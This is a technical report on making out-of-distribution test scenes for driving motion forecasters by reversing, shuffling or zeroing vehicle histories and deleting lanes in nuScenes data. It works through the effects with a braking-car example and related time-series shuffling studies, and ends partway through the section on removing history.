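# Synthetic out-of-distribution test scenarios built from recorded driving data

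## Recorded scenes, motion forecasters and tests on unfamiliar input

A motion forecaster is a model that predicts where road users will go in the next few seconds. Its input is a map of the road and a few seconds of their recent movement. A self-driving car's planner, the software that chooses the car's path, needs these predictions to rule out paths that could end in a collision. Most forecasters today are neural networks trained and tested on recordings of real traffic.

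Those recordings cover only part of what a car will meet. In their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy often drops sharply when road layouts, traffic densities or driving customs are missing from the training data. Researchers can study this problem without recording anything new by changing a recorded scene. They play a car's history backwards, blank out half of it, delete most of the lanes or remove other road users. The rule for making the change is called a perturbation, and the result is called an altered scene. The aim is to produce a test scene that is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the forecaster's training data.

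### What a recorded scene contains

A car fitted with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) records data as it drives through a city. Annotators or software then locate each vehicle and pedestrian in the data at regular intervals and link the sightings of the same object. This gives each road user a track, which is a list of its positions and their times, usually with heading and speed. A scene consists of the tracks from one stretch of driving and a map of the area.

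nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, is a typical case. According to *nuScenes* (2019), its makers picked 1000 scenes of 20 seconds each, favouring interesting ones such as dense traffic, and annotated them at 2 Hz, or once every half second. They also supplied a map with 11 layers of information. Other datasets are finer in time. nuPlan, for instance, has a sampling rate of 10 Hz, as *Driving is a Game* (2025), a paper on combining prediction with planning, notes.

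Human annotators drew the boxes around vehicles in nuScenes, so its tracks are probably cleaner than those a car's own software produces in traffic. Wang and colleagues observe that most forecasting benchmarks assume such clean histories. Training only on this kind of data exposes a forecaster to few of the gaps and errors that real perception systems produce, which is one reason to add some artificially.

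Researchers turn a track into a test example by choosing a moment of prediction and splitting the track there. The states up to and including that moment are the history. The path the vehicle then took is the recorded future, which serves as the correct answer. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction Conditioned on Lane-Graph Traversals* (Deo, Wolff and Beijbom, 2021) uses the standard nuScenes task, in which a model predicts the next 6 seconds from 2 seconds of history. At 2 Hz, a complete history has five states, counting the present one, and the future has twelve. In a 20-second scene, the split can fall anywhere between the 2nd and the 14th second, so one car can supply many overlapping examples.

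A constructed example will be useful from here on. A car drives straight along its lane and brakes at a steady 2 m/s². At the moment of prediction its speed is 10 m/s. With distances measured along the lane from its present position, its position at time *t* is 10*t* − *t*², which gives these states:

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance since previous state (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −24 | 14 | |
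| −1.5 | −17.25 | 13 | 6.75 |
| −1.0 | −11 | 12 | 6.25 |
| −0.5 | −5.25 | 11 | 5.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.25 |
| +0.5 | 4.75 | 9 | 4.75 |

The first five rows are the history, and the last row is the start of the recorded future. Each step is half a metre shorter than the one before, which shows the braking. A forecaster that receives only positions can still recover the speed and deceleration, as long as the positions arrive in the right order and at the right spacing.

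### What a forecaster receives and returns

The forecaster predicts the motion of one road user, the target vehicle. It receives the target's history, the histories of nearby road users and the part of the map around the target. Models differ in what these histories contain. Deo and colleagues give their forecaster the position, speed, acceleration and yaw rate (the rate at which the vehicle turns) at every time step, plus a marker that separates pedestrians from vehicles. For the braking car, the forecaster therefore receives the speeds 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 m/s directly and does not have to work them out from the positions. *LaPred* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the target's past by its coordinates only.

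The dataset's own coordinates differ from these. On a city map, the braking car might be 1,310 m east and 872 m north of a reference point, on a street that runs north-east. Another car braking in exactly the same way on a different street could have quite different coordinates. Forecasters avoid this problem by using target-centred coordinates. Kim and colleagues subtract the target's present position from its whole history, which puts its latest state at (0, 0). Deo and colleagues also rotate the scene so that one axis points in the target's current direction of motion. After both steps, the two braking cars have the same history, and the forecaster can apply what it has learnt on one street to another.

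Because of this choice of frame, the target's history ends at the origin in every training example, and a moving car normally approaches the origin from behind. A perturbation that breaks this pattern produces input unlike any training example, even if each position in it is ordinary on its own.

Missing states need separate treatment. A lorry may have hidden the target for a second, or the target may have only just come within range of the sensors. Neural networks generally work on arrays of fixed size, so the software has to fill the empty places, usually with zeros. In target-centred coordinates, though, zero is the target's current position. Suppose the braking car came into view one second ago. Its first two states are missing, and with zeros in their place its positions along the lane are 0, 0, −11, −5.25, 0. The car then appears to stand still, jump 11 metres backwards and drive forward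 again.

A validity flag removes the ambiguity by marking each state as observed (1) or filler (0), and a forecaster can use it to leave the filler out of its calculations. The flags for the late-arriving car are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Whether a perturbation also updates these flags can matter as much as how it changes the positions, because the flags determine whether a row of zeros represents missing data or, falsely, a standing car. Maps raise the same issue. The model of Kim and colleagues expects a fixed number of candidate lanes, and vectors of zeros fill the remaining places when the map has fewer lanes near the target.

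A forecaster returns *k* different paths, often with a probability for each, because one past can lead to several futures. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left. The car's history may not show which it will do. In the model of Deo and colleagues, a path is a list of twelve points, one for each half second of the 6-second future. The model draws many candidate paths (200 during training), then groups them into the few it returns.

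### Measuring the error

Scoring compares the *k* paths with the one recorded future. The two commonest measures are the minimum average displacement error (minADE) and the minimum final displacement error (minFDE), both in metres. Let $\hat{y}^{\,i}_t$ be the position on the *i*-th predicted path at time step *t*, let $y_t$ be the recorded position and let *T* be the number of steps. Then

$$\text{minADE}_k=\min_{1\le i\le k}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,i}_t-y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_k=\min_{1\le i\le k}\;\lVert \hat{y}^{\,i}_T-y_T\rVert .$$

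The first is the average distance along the best path, and the second is the distance between the true endpoint and the nearest predicted endpoint. The miss rate is the share of test examples in which all *k* paths are off by more than a set distance (2 m in the nuScenes task). Benchmarks differ on whether that distance applies to the last point or to the worst point of a path.

Suppose the braking car continues to slow at the same rate for 2 seconds, and a forecaster predicts two paths for it. On path A, the car keeps its speed of 10 m/s. On path B, it slows abruptly and then speeds up again.

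| Time (s) | Recorded (m) | Path A (m) | Error of A (m) | Path B (m) | Error of B (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 5 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 12.75 | 15 | 2.25 | 10 | 2.75 |
| 2.0 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 14.5 | 1.5 |

Path A's average error is 7.5 / 4 = 1.875 m and path B's is 8.5 / 4 = 2.125 m, so minADE₂ is 1.875 m, from path A. Path B is closer at the last point, so minFDE₂ is its final error of 1.5 m. With a 2 m threshold, the example is not a miss when judged by the error at the last point, but it is a miss when judged by each path's largest error, which is 4 m for A and 2.75 m for B.

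All three measures are calculated from the best path in a forecaster's set, chosen with hindsight. They ignore the probability the forecaster gave that path, and adding paths can never worsen the score. Deo and colleagues report that going from five paths to ten on nuScenes lowers minADE from 1.30 m to 1.00 m and the miss rate from 61% to 37%, so a score is hard to interpret without its *k*. On altered scenes, a forecaster that responds to strange input by spreading its paths widely may score nearly as well on minADE, even though the spread-out set would be much less useful to a planner.

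Error also depends on the prediction horizon. For path A, it grows with the square of time, from 25 cm after half a second to 4 m after two seconds. The motion prediction challenge run by the robotaxi company Waymo scores entries at 3, 5 and 8 seconds and separately for each type of road user, whereas nuScenes uses a single 6-second future, so errors in metres from the two are not directly comparable. Comparing an altered scene with its original avoids these difficulties, provided that *k*, the horizon and the recorded future stay the same.

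### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a probability distribution over possible inputs. A new scene is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. Nobody can write down the distribution of traffic scenes, so in practice researchers judge whether test data are OOD by how they obtained the data or by some measure of how much the data differ from the training set.

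Both terms describe a relation between test data and a particular training set. For example, the plan for Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* task removes every example of precipitation from the training data and includes precipitation in the shifted test data. A wet street in a familiar city is therefore OOD for a forecaster trained on that data, but not for one trained on a year of ordinary driving, including in rain.

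The sampling rate works in the same way. If a forecaster trained on positions 0.1 s apart receives the braking car's positions, which are 0.5 s apart, without time stamps, the final step of 5.25 m implies a speed of 52.5 m/s, or 189 km/h. The numbers are the same as in the table, and only the training data have changed. LAformer, discussed below, has versions for both settings. Its developers trained it on nuScenes, and *Driving is a Game* reports a version retrained from scratch on nuPlan. A scene can be in-distribution for one version and OOD for the other, even though they share the same architecture.

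Altering a scene does not necessarily make it OOD. If developers train a forecaster on histories with random gaps, a test that blanks out part of the history to create similar gaps gives the forecaster familiar input.

Wang and colleagues divide departures from the training data into three types, which can occur together. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a new city has more roundabouts. In a label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, as when more cars turn. In a concept shift, the link between input and outcome changes. For example, drivers in two countries may approach a crossing in the same way, but yield in one country and carry on in the other. The perturbations in this report change the input and keep the recorded future, so they produce at least a covariate shift. Some may also break the link between input and outcome, because the recorded future followed the vehicle's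 original history.

How familiar a scene is does not determine how hard it is to predict. An OOD scene can be easy, such as a car creeping along an odd-looking road with nowhere to turn. A car reaching an everyday T-junction is in-distribution but can be very hard to predict, because it may turn left or right and no amount of further training data will settle which. This uncertainty, which comes from the variability of traffic itself, is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learnt, and more data can reduce it.

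Researchers can obtain a shifted test in several ways:

- They can alter recorded scenes, which needs no new driving and leaves an unaltered original for every altered scene.
- They can keep one kind of scene, such as turns at junctions, out of training and test only on that kind.
- They can train on one dataset and test on another, from a different city or a different set of sensors.

### The study by Distelzweig and colleagues

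The four perturbations that give this report its main examples come from Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. The group works at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg. It released a first version in October 2024 and a revision, under a new title, in February 2025. Its main subject is uncertainty: the researchers wanted to measure how unsure a forecaster is, to separate the aleatoric part from the epistemic part, and to find out whether either part gives warning of a bad prediction. For that they needed scenes that were unfamiliar to their forecasters, and they made them by altering nuScenes:

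- RevertEGO reverses the history of the target vehicle.
- ScrambleEGO puts the history of the target vehicle in random order.
- Blackout sets half of the history to zero, for the target and for all surrounding vehicles.
- LaneDeletion deletes a random three quarters of the lanes that the forecaster considers.

In these names, "Ego" refers to the target vehicle, although it normally means the self-driving or recording car. The study also combines ScrambleEGO with LaneDeletion, and those two with Blackout, bringing the total to six altered versions of the data. Distelzweig and colleagues present removing history and lanes as a way to imitate a failed perception system. This is plausible for Blackout and LaneDeletion, but it is harder to think of a malfunction that would reverse the order of a car's positions.

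The study uses three forecasters with published code, all of which rely on both the history and the lanes. LaPred, by Kim and colleagues, finds lanes near the target and extends each one along the road network to a set length. It pairs each candidate lane with the nearest other vehicle ahead of the target. It then estimates which lane the target will follow and weights its information accordingly.

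PGP, a model by Deo and colleagues, divides lane centrelines into pieces of at most 20 m. It links each piece to the next one along the lane, and to neighbouring lanes where a lane change is possible. PGP then samples routes through the resulting network and predicts a path for each. Its map covers 50 m to either side of the target, 80 m ahead and 20 m behind. LAformer represents lane centrelines and the histories of road users as vectors, scores each lane by how likely the target is to follow it, and predicts for one target at a time.

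Because of these differences, the same perturbation can degrade some models more than others. PGP receives speed and acceleration as separate inputs, so how a reversed history affects it may depend on whether those values are reversed along with the positions. The study's short definitions do not specify such details.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested each forecaster alone and in ensembles of three models, whose predictions they combined. Some ensembles contained three separately trained copies of one forecaster, and one contained LaPred, PGP and LAformer. The rest contained three variants of a single trained model, created with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. The study measures epistemic uncertainty by how much an ensemble's members disagree, so it has no such measure for a forecaster tested alone.

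On the original scenes, the single forecasters had a minADE₅ of 1.28 m (PGP), 1.51 m (LAformer) and 1.53 m (LaPred). With ten paths, LAformer and PGP were nearly equal, at 0.95 m and 0.96 m, and LaPred's error was 1.17 m. These figures are the baselines for the altered scenes, where errors rose overall. A rise of half a metre would be large, since it is well over a third of PGP's normal error with five paths.

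## Reversing and shuffling the target vehicle's history

RevertEGO and ScrambleEGO change only the order in which the forecaster receives the target vehicle's recorded states. The map and the other road users stay the same. Each state in the altered history still gives a position and speed that the car really had. The time slots are fixed, so the forecaster treats the first state it receives as two seconds old and the last as current.

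### The two procedures

Let the history be a list of *n* states, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with the oldest first, so that $x_n$ is the current state. A complete nuScenes history has *n* = 5. Reversal fills each slot from the opposite end of the list:

$$x'_i = x_{n+1-i}$$

Shuffling uses a permutation π, which is a random rearrangement of the numbers 1 to *n*:

$$x'_i = x_{\pi(i)}$$

Both procedures take only a few lines of pseudocode:

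```
REVERSE(x, n)
    for i = 1 to n
        y[i] = x[n + 1 - i]
    return y

SHUFFLE(x, n, seed)
    start the random number generator from seed
    y = copy of x
    for i = n down to 2
        j = random whole number from 1 to i
        swap y[i] and y[j]
    return y
```

The loop in SHUFFLE uses the Fisher–Yates method, which makes every order equally likely. Starting the loop at *n* − 1 instead of *n* keeps the current state in place.

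The appendix in which Distelzweig and colleagues describe their perturbations has only one short sentence for each of the two. Elsewhere they define the history as an array with a row for every time step and a column for every feature, such as coordinates, velocities and accelerations. The natural reading is that they reorder whole rows of this array. Anyone who wanted to repeat the test would still have to guess:

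- whether the reordering comes before or after the software centres the scene on the target
- whether speeds, accelerations and headings move with the positions, and whether they get new values or signs
- whether the current state takes part
- what happens to the validity flags of a vehicle with missing states
- how many random orders the group drew, from which seed, and whether all three forecasters received the same ones.

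The appendix defines LaneDeletion as deleting lanes "considered by the model", which suggests that the researchers altered the input after it had been prepared for each forecaster. If they treated histories the same way, they reordered them after centring. This phrase is the only hint about the order of these steps, and it is weak evidence. The order makes a large difference, as the example of the braking car shows.

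### The braking car in reverse

The table gives the car's positions along its lane in the original history and in two versions of the reversed one.

| Time slot (s) | Original (m) | Reversed, coordinates fixed (m) | Reversed, then re-centred and turned (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| −1.5 | −17.25 | −5.25 | −18.75 |
| −1.0 | −11 | −11 | −13 |
| −0.5 | −5.25 | −17.25 | −6.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −24 | 0 |

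With fixed coordinates, the car appears to drive backwards along its lane, at 10.5 m/s over the first half second and 13.5 m/s over the last, and ends 24 m behind its true position. The next point of the recorded future is 4.75 m ahead of the true position, so the car would have to cover 28.75 m in half a second, a speed of 57.5 m/s (207 km/h).

This version reverses the motion and also moves the end of the history away from the origin, where it was in every training example. The misplaced endpoint alone could cause a large error, so such an error would be little evidence of whether the forecaster had learnt which way cars drive.

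Re-centring removes the misplaced endpoint. The software subtracts the new last position, −24 m, from every row and turns the scene by 180 degrees so that the car again faces its direction of motion. The steps between states are now 5.25, 5.75, 6.25 and 6.75 m, which correspond to 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5 m/s. The car now appears to accelerate normally at 2 m/s², and the reversal cannot be detected from the positions. If the software subtracts the last position but does not turn the scene, the positions are 24, 18.75, 13, 6.75 and 0 m, and the car drives backwards to the origin.

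The effect of RevertEGO also depends on how the software handles the map. If it rebuilds the whole scene around the new last state, the lanes turn with the car, which then drives against the traffic. If it transforms only the history and leaves the map in its original frame, the car is back at its true position and faces the right way, and only seems to speed up where it really slowed down. This removes most of what makes the scene unfamiliar, so RevertEGO comes closer to testing how the forecaster responds to a false speed trend.

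Reversing the history also swaps left and right turns. If a car has just turned left, its reversed history follows the same curve from the other end, so once the path is re-centred and rotated, the car appears to have turned right.

Reversal leaves some histories unchanged. A car that drives straight at a constant speed produces the same positions after re-centring and turning, and a parked car produces the same positions in any order. *ORDO* (2026), a method for teaching video models to recognise motion, pairs training clips of speeding up with clips of slowing down, because each is the other played backwards, and treats constant speed as having no reversal partner. Such cases may be common in driving data. *MASAR* (2026), a system that detects road users and forecasts their paths, attributes the success of a constant-velocity assumption in detection to the many static objects in nuScenes.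 A forecasting test set may contain fewer parked cars than a detection set, but an average over all targets will still mix scenes that reversal changes drastically with scenes that it hardly changes. Separate results for steady, braking, accelerating and turning targets would be easier to interpret.

### Speed, acceleration and heading as separate inputs

So far, the car's history has contained only positions. Many forecasters, including PGP, receive more. The one in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), for instance, receives each road user's position, heading, velocity and bounding-box size at every step. If a program reverses the order of whole rows, the other values move with the positions, and some no longer fit the motion.

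| Input | Rows reversed, values untouched | A car that really drives the reversed path forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Acceleration along the direction of travel (m/s²) | −2 in every row | +2 in every row |
| Heading | Original direction | Turned by 180° |
| Yaw rate in a bend | Original sign | Opposite sign |

Speed needs only the new order, but velocity would also need a new sign because it has a direction. In the untouched rows, the speed rises by 1 m/s every half second while the acceleration column still contains the value for braking. No real car produces this combination. A forecaster's prediction will depend on the weight it gives each column. From a last speed of 14 m/s, the car would travel 24 m in the next 2 seconds at an acceleration of −2 m/s² and 32 m at +2 m/s², whereas the real car covered 16 m.

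Another program might reverse the position columns and leave the other columns unchanged. The last row would still contain the true current speed of 10 m/s and the true acceleration of −2 m/s². Those two numbers are enough to calculate the correct 16 m, so a forecaster that had learnt to use them could ignore the reversed positions.

Time stamps raise a similar problem, because a model that receives them could in principle sort shuffled events back into order. This is possible when each event's time stamp moves with it, as in a shuffling experiment in *MambaTG* (2026), which presents a model that predicts links in networks changing over time. If the time stamps stay in their slots, the original order can't be recovered from them.

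Distelzweig and colleagues found that, with five paths, reversing the history raised PGP's error far more than shuffling it did, whereas LaPred's error rose slightly more under shuffling. Differences in input may explain this odd result, but their description of the procedure is too short to check.

The cleanest fix is to reorder the positions first and then calculate speed, acceleration and heading from them. This gives a consistent history after a reversal, but values that no vehicle could reach after a shuffle.

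### The braking car shuffled

One possible shuffle puts the car at −11, 0, −24, −5.25 and −17.25 m. At half-second intervals, the implied velocities are 22, −48, 37.5 and −24 m/s, where a minus sign means driving backwards. To change from each velocity to the next within half a second, the car would have to accelerate or brake at 123 to 171 m/s², roughly 12 to 17 times the acceleration of gravity. Re-centring the coordinates moves the last state to the origin but doesn't remove the jumps, and neither does any other choice of coordinate frame.

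The speed column looks much more normal. If each recorded speed moves with its position, the column contains 12, 10, 14, 11 and 13 m/s. These values are all plausible, and the last is only 3 m/s above the true current speed. The shuffle is therefore a mild disturbance for a forecaster that relies mainly on this column, but an extreme one for a forecaster that calculates speeds from positions.

The sampling rate also affects how severe a given shuffling rule is. A 24 m jump between neighbouring states implies a speed of 48 m/s in nuScenes, which is sampled at 2 Hz, but 240 m/s in nuPlan, which is sampled at 10 Hz. Results for shuffled histories from the two datasets would therefore not be comparable.

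Five states have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. One is the original, so on average one shuffle in 120 leaves the scene unaltered. Another is the reversal. The current state stays last in 24 of the 120 orders. A shuffle that fixes the current state draws from these 24, which include the original but not the reversal.

Fixing the current state matters because a full shuffle usually moves the car. With fixed coordinates, the position in the last slot is on average 11.5 m from the car's true position (the mean of 24, 17.25, 11, 5.25 and 0). Reversal always produces the largest displacement, 24 m.

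Random shuffles can differ widely even when the current state is fixed. Swapping only the two oldest states gives positions of −17.25, −24, −11, −5.25 and 0 m and leaves the last two steps as recorded. The order −11, −24, −5.25, −17.25, 0 makes the car reach its current position at 34.5 m/s.

Because of this, one random draw per scene is weak evidence about that scene. Much of the random variation will average out over a large test set, but it can still distort a comparison between forecasters if each receives different orders. Publishing the random generator's seed (its starting number) lets other researchers reproduce the draws and give every forecaster the same ones.

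Researchers in other fields also repeat the shuffle. *Generating Causal Temporal Interaction Graphs for Counterfactual Validation of Temporal Link Prediction* (2026) compares scores on the original test data with scores on ten shuffled copies. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which covers models of human choices, draws 50 random orders per case and measures how much the predicted probabilities vary. Because there are only five states, a nuScenes test could run all 24 or all 120 orders instead of a random sample.

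The severity of shuffling or reversal can also be varied. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025), a study of human motion in generated videos, uses a number from 0.1 to 1.0 to set the share of frames shuffled or the length of the segment reversed. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) permutes events within windows of different sizes, up to the full sequence, to distinguish reliance on local order from reliance on global order. ScrambleEGO, as published, has no severity scale. A driving equivalent would swap only neighbouring states at first, then move states further along the sequence.

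### Shuffling at the test and shuffling in training

RevertEGO and ScrambleEGO alter the test data, while the forecaster has been trained on histories in the correct order. An experiment that also retrains the forecaster on shuffled data tests something different.

*Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) makes this distinction for brain scans. The study shuffled the frames of each seven-frame input in both training and testing, to measure how much the original order helps a model that can adapt to a new one. When every sample had the same new order, a simple network performed almost as well as before, because its first layer can learn any fixed arrangement of its inputs. A forecaster trained on consistently reversed positions could probably learn its task equally well. If so, a large error under RevertEGO would reflect the order the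 forecaster was trained on rather than a loss of information, since a reversed list contains everything the original does.

A forecaster might also cope well with a shuffled history because it saw reordered input in training. The method in *Sliding-Window Reordering with Overlap Averaging* (2026), for example, cuts a time series into overlapping patches and shuffles some of them to create extra training examples.

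### What the prediction can reveal

Reversal tests whether a forecaster uses the vehicle's direction of travel and trends in its speed. Shuffling is a broader test because it disrupts any use of temporal order. Four simple prediction rules show why neither test isolates one of these abilities.

The table gives the distance each rule predicts the braking car will travel over the next 2 seconds. After reordering the positions, the software re-centres and rotates them, and each recorded speed stays with its position, unchanged. The "shuffled" column uses the order −11, 0, −24, −5.25, −17.25, and the last column uses −11, −24, −5.25, −17.25, 0.

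| Prediction rule | Original (m) | Reversed (m) | Shuffled (m) | Shuffled, current state fixed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the average of the speed column | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Continue at the last value in the speed column | 20 | 28 | 26 | 20 |
| Continue at the speed of the last step between positions | 21 | 27 | 48 | 69 |
| Continue the trend of the last two steps | 16 | 32 | 356 | 362 |

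The averaging rule gives 24 m every time because it uses all five states but not their order. The trend rule is the only one that predicts the recorded 16 m, and its prediction changes the most. Order tests are hard to interpret in general, because a forecaster that uses its history well can change its prediction more than one that ignores it.

A forecaster's prediction can change under reversal even if the forecaster ignores the trend. The rule that copies the last recorded speed changes its prediction by 8 m because reversal puts a different speed in the last slot. The trend rule changes its prediction by 16 m. Real forecasters are harder to tell apart by the size of the change, so it is better to fix the current state. The last column of the table shows that the last-speed rule then returns to exactly 20 m, and only the predictions of rules that use older positions still change. Running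 the shuffle once with the current state fixed and once without would show how much of the effect comes from the last slot.

An unchanged prediction has several possible explanations besides an indifference to motion:

- **The last state.** The current speed, acceleration and yaw rate already summarise the recent past. If they stay in the last row, the four older rows may add little.
- **The map.** On a single lane with no junction, most futures follow the lane. The forecaster may predict a typical drive along it regardless of the history.
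- **Precomputed speed.** A reordered speed column still contains reasonable values, and a forecaster that averages them will barely notice the change.

A prediction that stays the same when the history is reordered can also be correct. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* includes a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. Each set of three is independent of the last, so a good model's predictions should not depend on the order of the sets. In another task, each offer depends on the previous answer, so order should affect the predictions. Parked and steadily moving cars resemble the first task, while braking or turning cars resemble the second.

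It also helps to measure the distance between the paths predicted before and after the perturbation, because a prediction can change while its error stays the same. For example, two paths on opposite sides of the recorded future can have the same minADE. The distance between the predicted paths doesn't depend on the recorded future, so it can be used without deciding whether that future is still the right answer.

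### Order tests in time-series forecasting

Researchers who forecast quantities such as electricity demand and exchange rates have used shuffled input for longer, and they too have disagreed about what the results mean.

The dispute concerns Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their central operation, self-attention, compares every element of the input with every other but does not by itself account for their order. Developers supply the order by attaching a position code to each element. *You May Not Need Order in Time Series Forecasting* (2019) treated self-attention's lack of built-in order as an advantage. It proposed training Transformers on randomly sampled past values that need not be consecutive, arguing that the models could still make reasonable predictions.

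Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) took the opposite view in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* They compared Transformers with a one-layer linear model that predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. In one experiment, they either shuffled the whole input or swapped its first and second halves, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the rise in mean squared error, averaged over four prediction lengths, for daily exchange rates and for ETTh1, a set of hourly measurements from electricity transformers.

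| Model | Exchange rates, shuffled | Exchange rates, halves exchanged | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.3% | 46.8% | 81.1% | 4.8% |
| FEDformer | −0.1% | 0.2% | 73.3% | 3.4% |
| Autoformer | 0.1% | 1.1% | 56.9% | 0.5% |
| Informer | 2.0% | 0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% |

(The published averages for Informer, one of the three Transformers, seem to have changed places between the two datasets. The values here follow from its individual results.)

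Zeng and colleagues conclude that the Transformers preserve little temporal order, while the linear model handles it naturally. The exchange-rate results could also have another explanation, which is that Informer's predictions were already so poor that shuffling could hardly make them worse. At the shortest prediction length, its error before any shuffling was 0.952, about twelve times that of the linear model.

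The linear model's sensitivity to shuffling is also hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues tested a baseline that repeats the last observed value, and on exchange rates it beat every Transformer by around 45%. At the shortest prediction length its error was 0.081, almost the same as the linear model's. The latest value may therefore contain most of what is predictable in these data. Shuffling replaces it with an older one, and that alone could explain much of the loss of accuracy. The same ambiguity applies to the braking car, because a full shuffle changes its apparent current position and speed.

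FEDformer lost 73% on ETTh1 but hardly anything on exchange rates, so its sensitivity to input order depends on the dataset. Swapping the two halves of the ETTh1 input did little harm, probably because electricity use follows a daily cycle. The standard Transformer input in this study is 96 hours long, so each half covers exactly two days and every value keeps its time of day. A perturbation that looks drastic can therefore preserve the pattern the model uses.

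Later work added evidence both for and against the idea that Transformers can use the order of their inputs. *tsGT* (2024), a reply to the criticism, presents a Transformer whose error rose from 0.057 to 0.283 in one comparison when its input was shuffled at test time. This counts against any claim that Transformers in general cannot use order.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasters built on large language models get their sensitivity to input order from the language model. They ran the same shuffles on three such forecasters and on versions with the language model removed or replaced by a small network. On ETTh1, a full shuffle raised the error of the forecaster Time-LLM by 51.8% and that of its version without any language model by 56.0%, so the language model was not the source of the sensitivity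 to order. The result was less clear for a second dataset, on influenza-like illness, where Time-LLM's error rose by 99.0% and the errors of its three altered versions rose by 73% to 77%.

By contrast, *From Images to Signals* (2025) found that forecasters and classifiers built on large vision models were more vulnerable overall to these perturbations than versions without the vision model. On a dataset of spoken Arabic digits, for instance, a full shuffle cut accuracy by 84.7% for the classifier with the vision model and by about 50% for the two simpler versions.

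The comparison with a stripped-down version of the same model is the part of these studies most worth copying in driving. If error rises on shuffled histories, the forecaster is sensitive to order in some way. But shuffling also changes the last slot, which holds the vehicle's current state. If error rises just as much in a version that receives only the current state and the map, the rise comes from the changed last slot rather than from any use of the sequence.

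### History in recent driving models

Driving studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly varied how much history a model receives, without changing its order. Their results are relevant to whether the last state and the map could be enough for prediction.

*HiMAP* (2026) presents a forecaster for situations in which the car cannot link a road user's sightings into a track. On the Argoverse 2 driving dataset, a version that received only the current state and the map predicted poorly, and recovering the missing history from maps of occupied space improved the results. On those data, at least, a road user's history contained useful information that the current state and map did not.

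Other experiments suggest that a short history is enough. *ForeSight* (2025) detects vehicles in camera images and forecasts their paths in one system. Its detection score rose from 0.361 with no past frames to 0.466 with four, but only to 0.467 with eight. Replacing the information carried over from earlier frames with purely spatial information raised its minADE by 3.4 m. The driving system in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) best balanced performance and efficiency with three past frames.

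None of these experiments can separate the effect of the observations' order from the effect of having more observations. Extra observations of a car also help a system average out measurement errors, and an average doesn't depend on order. Shuffling the history while keeping the current state fixed would test order alone, because the number of observations would stay the same.

*Reverberation* (2025) comes closer to testing whether order matters. It reversed, exchanged, zeroed and randomised parts of a learned matrix inside a trajectory forecaster, and the predicted paths changed at the corresponding time steps. The paper takes this as evidence that the matrix has a temporal structure. However, the experiment altered the trained model and left the input history in order. A forecaster can have such a structure in its weights and still return almost the same path for a shuffled history if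 its prediction depends mostly on the last state.

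## Removing part of the history

Reversal and shuffling keep every recorded state, but Blackout replaces half of the history with zeros for the target and all surrounding vehicles. A forecaster may then do worse because it has less information about the recent past and because the zeros may give it false information. How testers remove the states determines how much each factor contributes.

### The procedure

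The operation itself is simple:

```
BLACKOUT(history, flags, slots, update_flags)
    for each vehicle v in the scene
        for each time slot i in slots
            set every value in history[v][i] to 0
            if update_flags
                flags[v][i] = 0
    return history, flags
```

Distelzweig and colleagues describe the removal of half the history in one sentence, which doesn't specify which states are set to zero (`slots`) or whether their validity flags change from 1 to 0 (`update_flags`). The zeros could replace the older half, the newer half or scattered states. A complete history has five states, so "half" must mean two or three of them. A figure caption refers to removed "segments" of the history, which suggests consecutive states but not their position. If two states are removed, requiring them to be consecutive would reduce the possible choices from ten to four.

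The effect of the zeros also depends on whether they are written before or after the software centres the scene on the target. Suppose the target, the braking car, is 1,310 m east and 872 m north of the map's reference point. If two of its older states are set to zero before centring, they place the car at that reference point, almost 1.6 km away. Zeros written after centring place it at its own current position. The examples below assume zeros written after centring, which fits the hint that the researchers altered the input after it was prepared for each forecaster.

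With five paths, Blackout more than doubled each model's minADE, raising it by 2.20 m for PGP, 2.15 m for LAformer and 1.76 m for LaPred. For PGP, the increase was almost three times that under ScrambleEGO, although ScrambleEGO leaves the surrounding vehicles unchanged.

### Why zero is a value

In target-centred coordinates, zeros that aren't flagged as missing place a vehicle at the target's current position. If speed and heading are also zero, the row fully describes an ordinary state, in which the vehicle is stationary and faces the same way as the target.

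Setting the braking car's two oldest states to zero gives the same positions as those of the late-arriving car: 0, 0, −11, −5.25 and 0 m. The last three are correct, so a forecaster that relies mainly on recent motion could still predict well.

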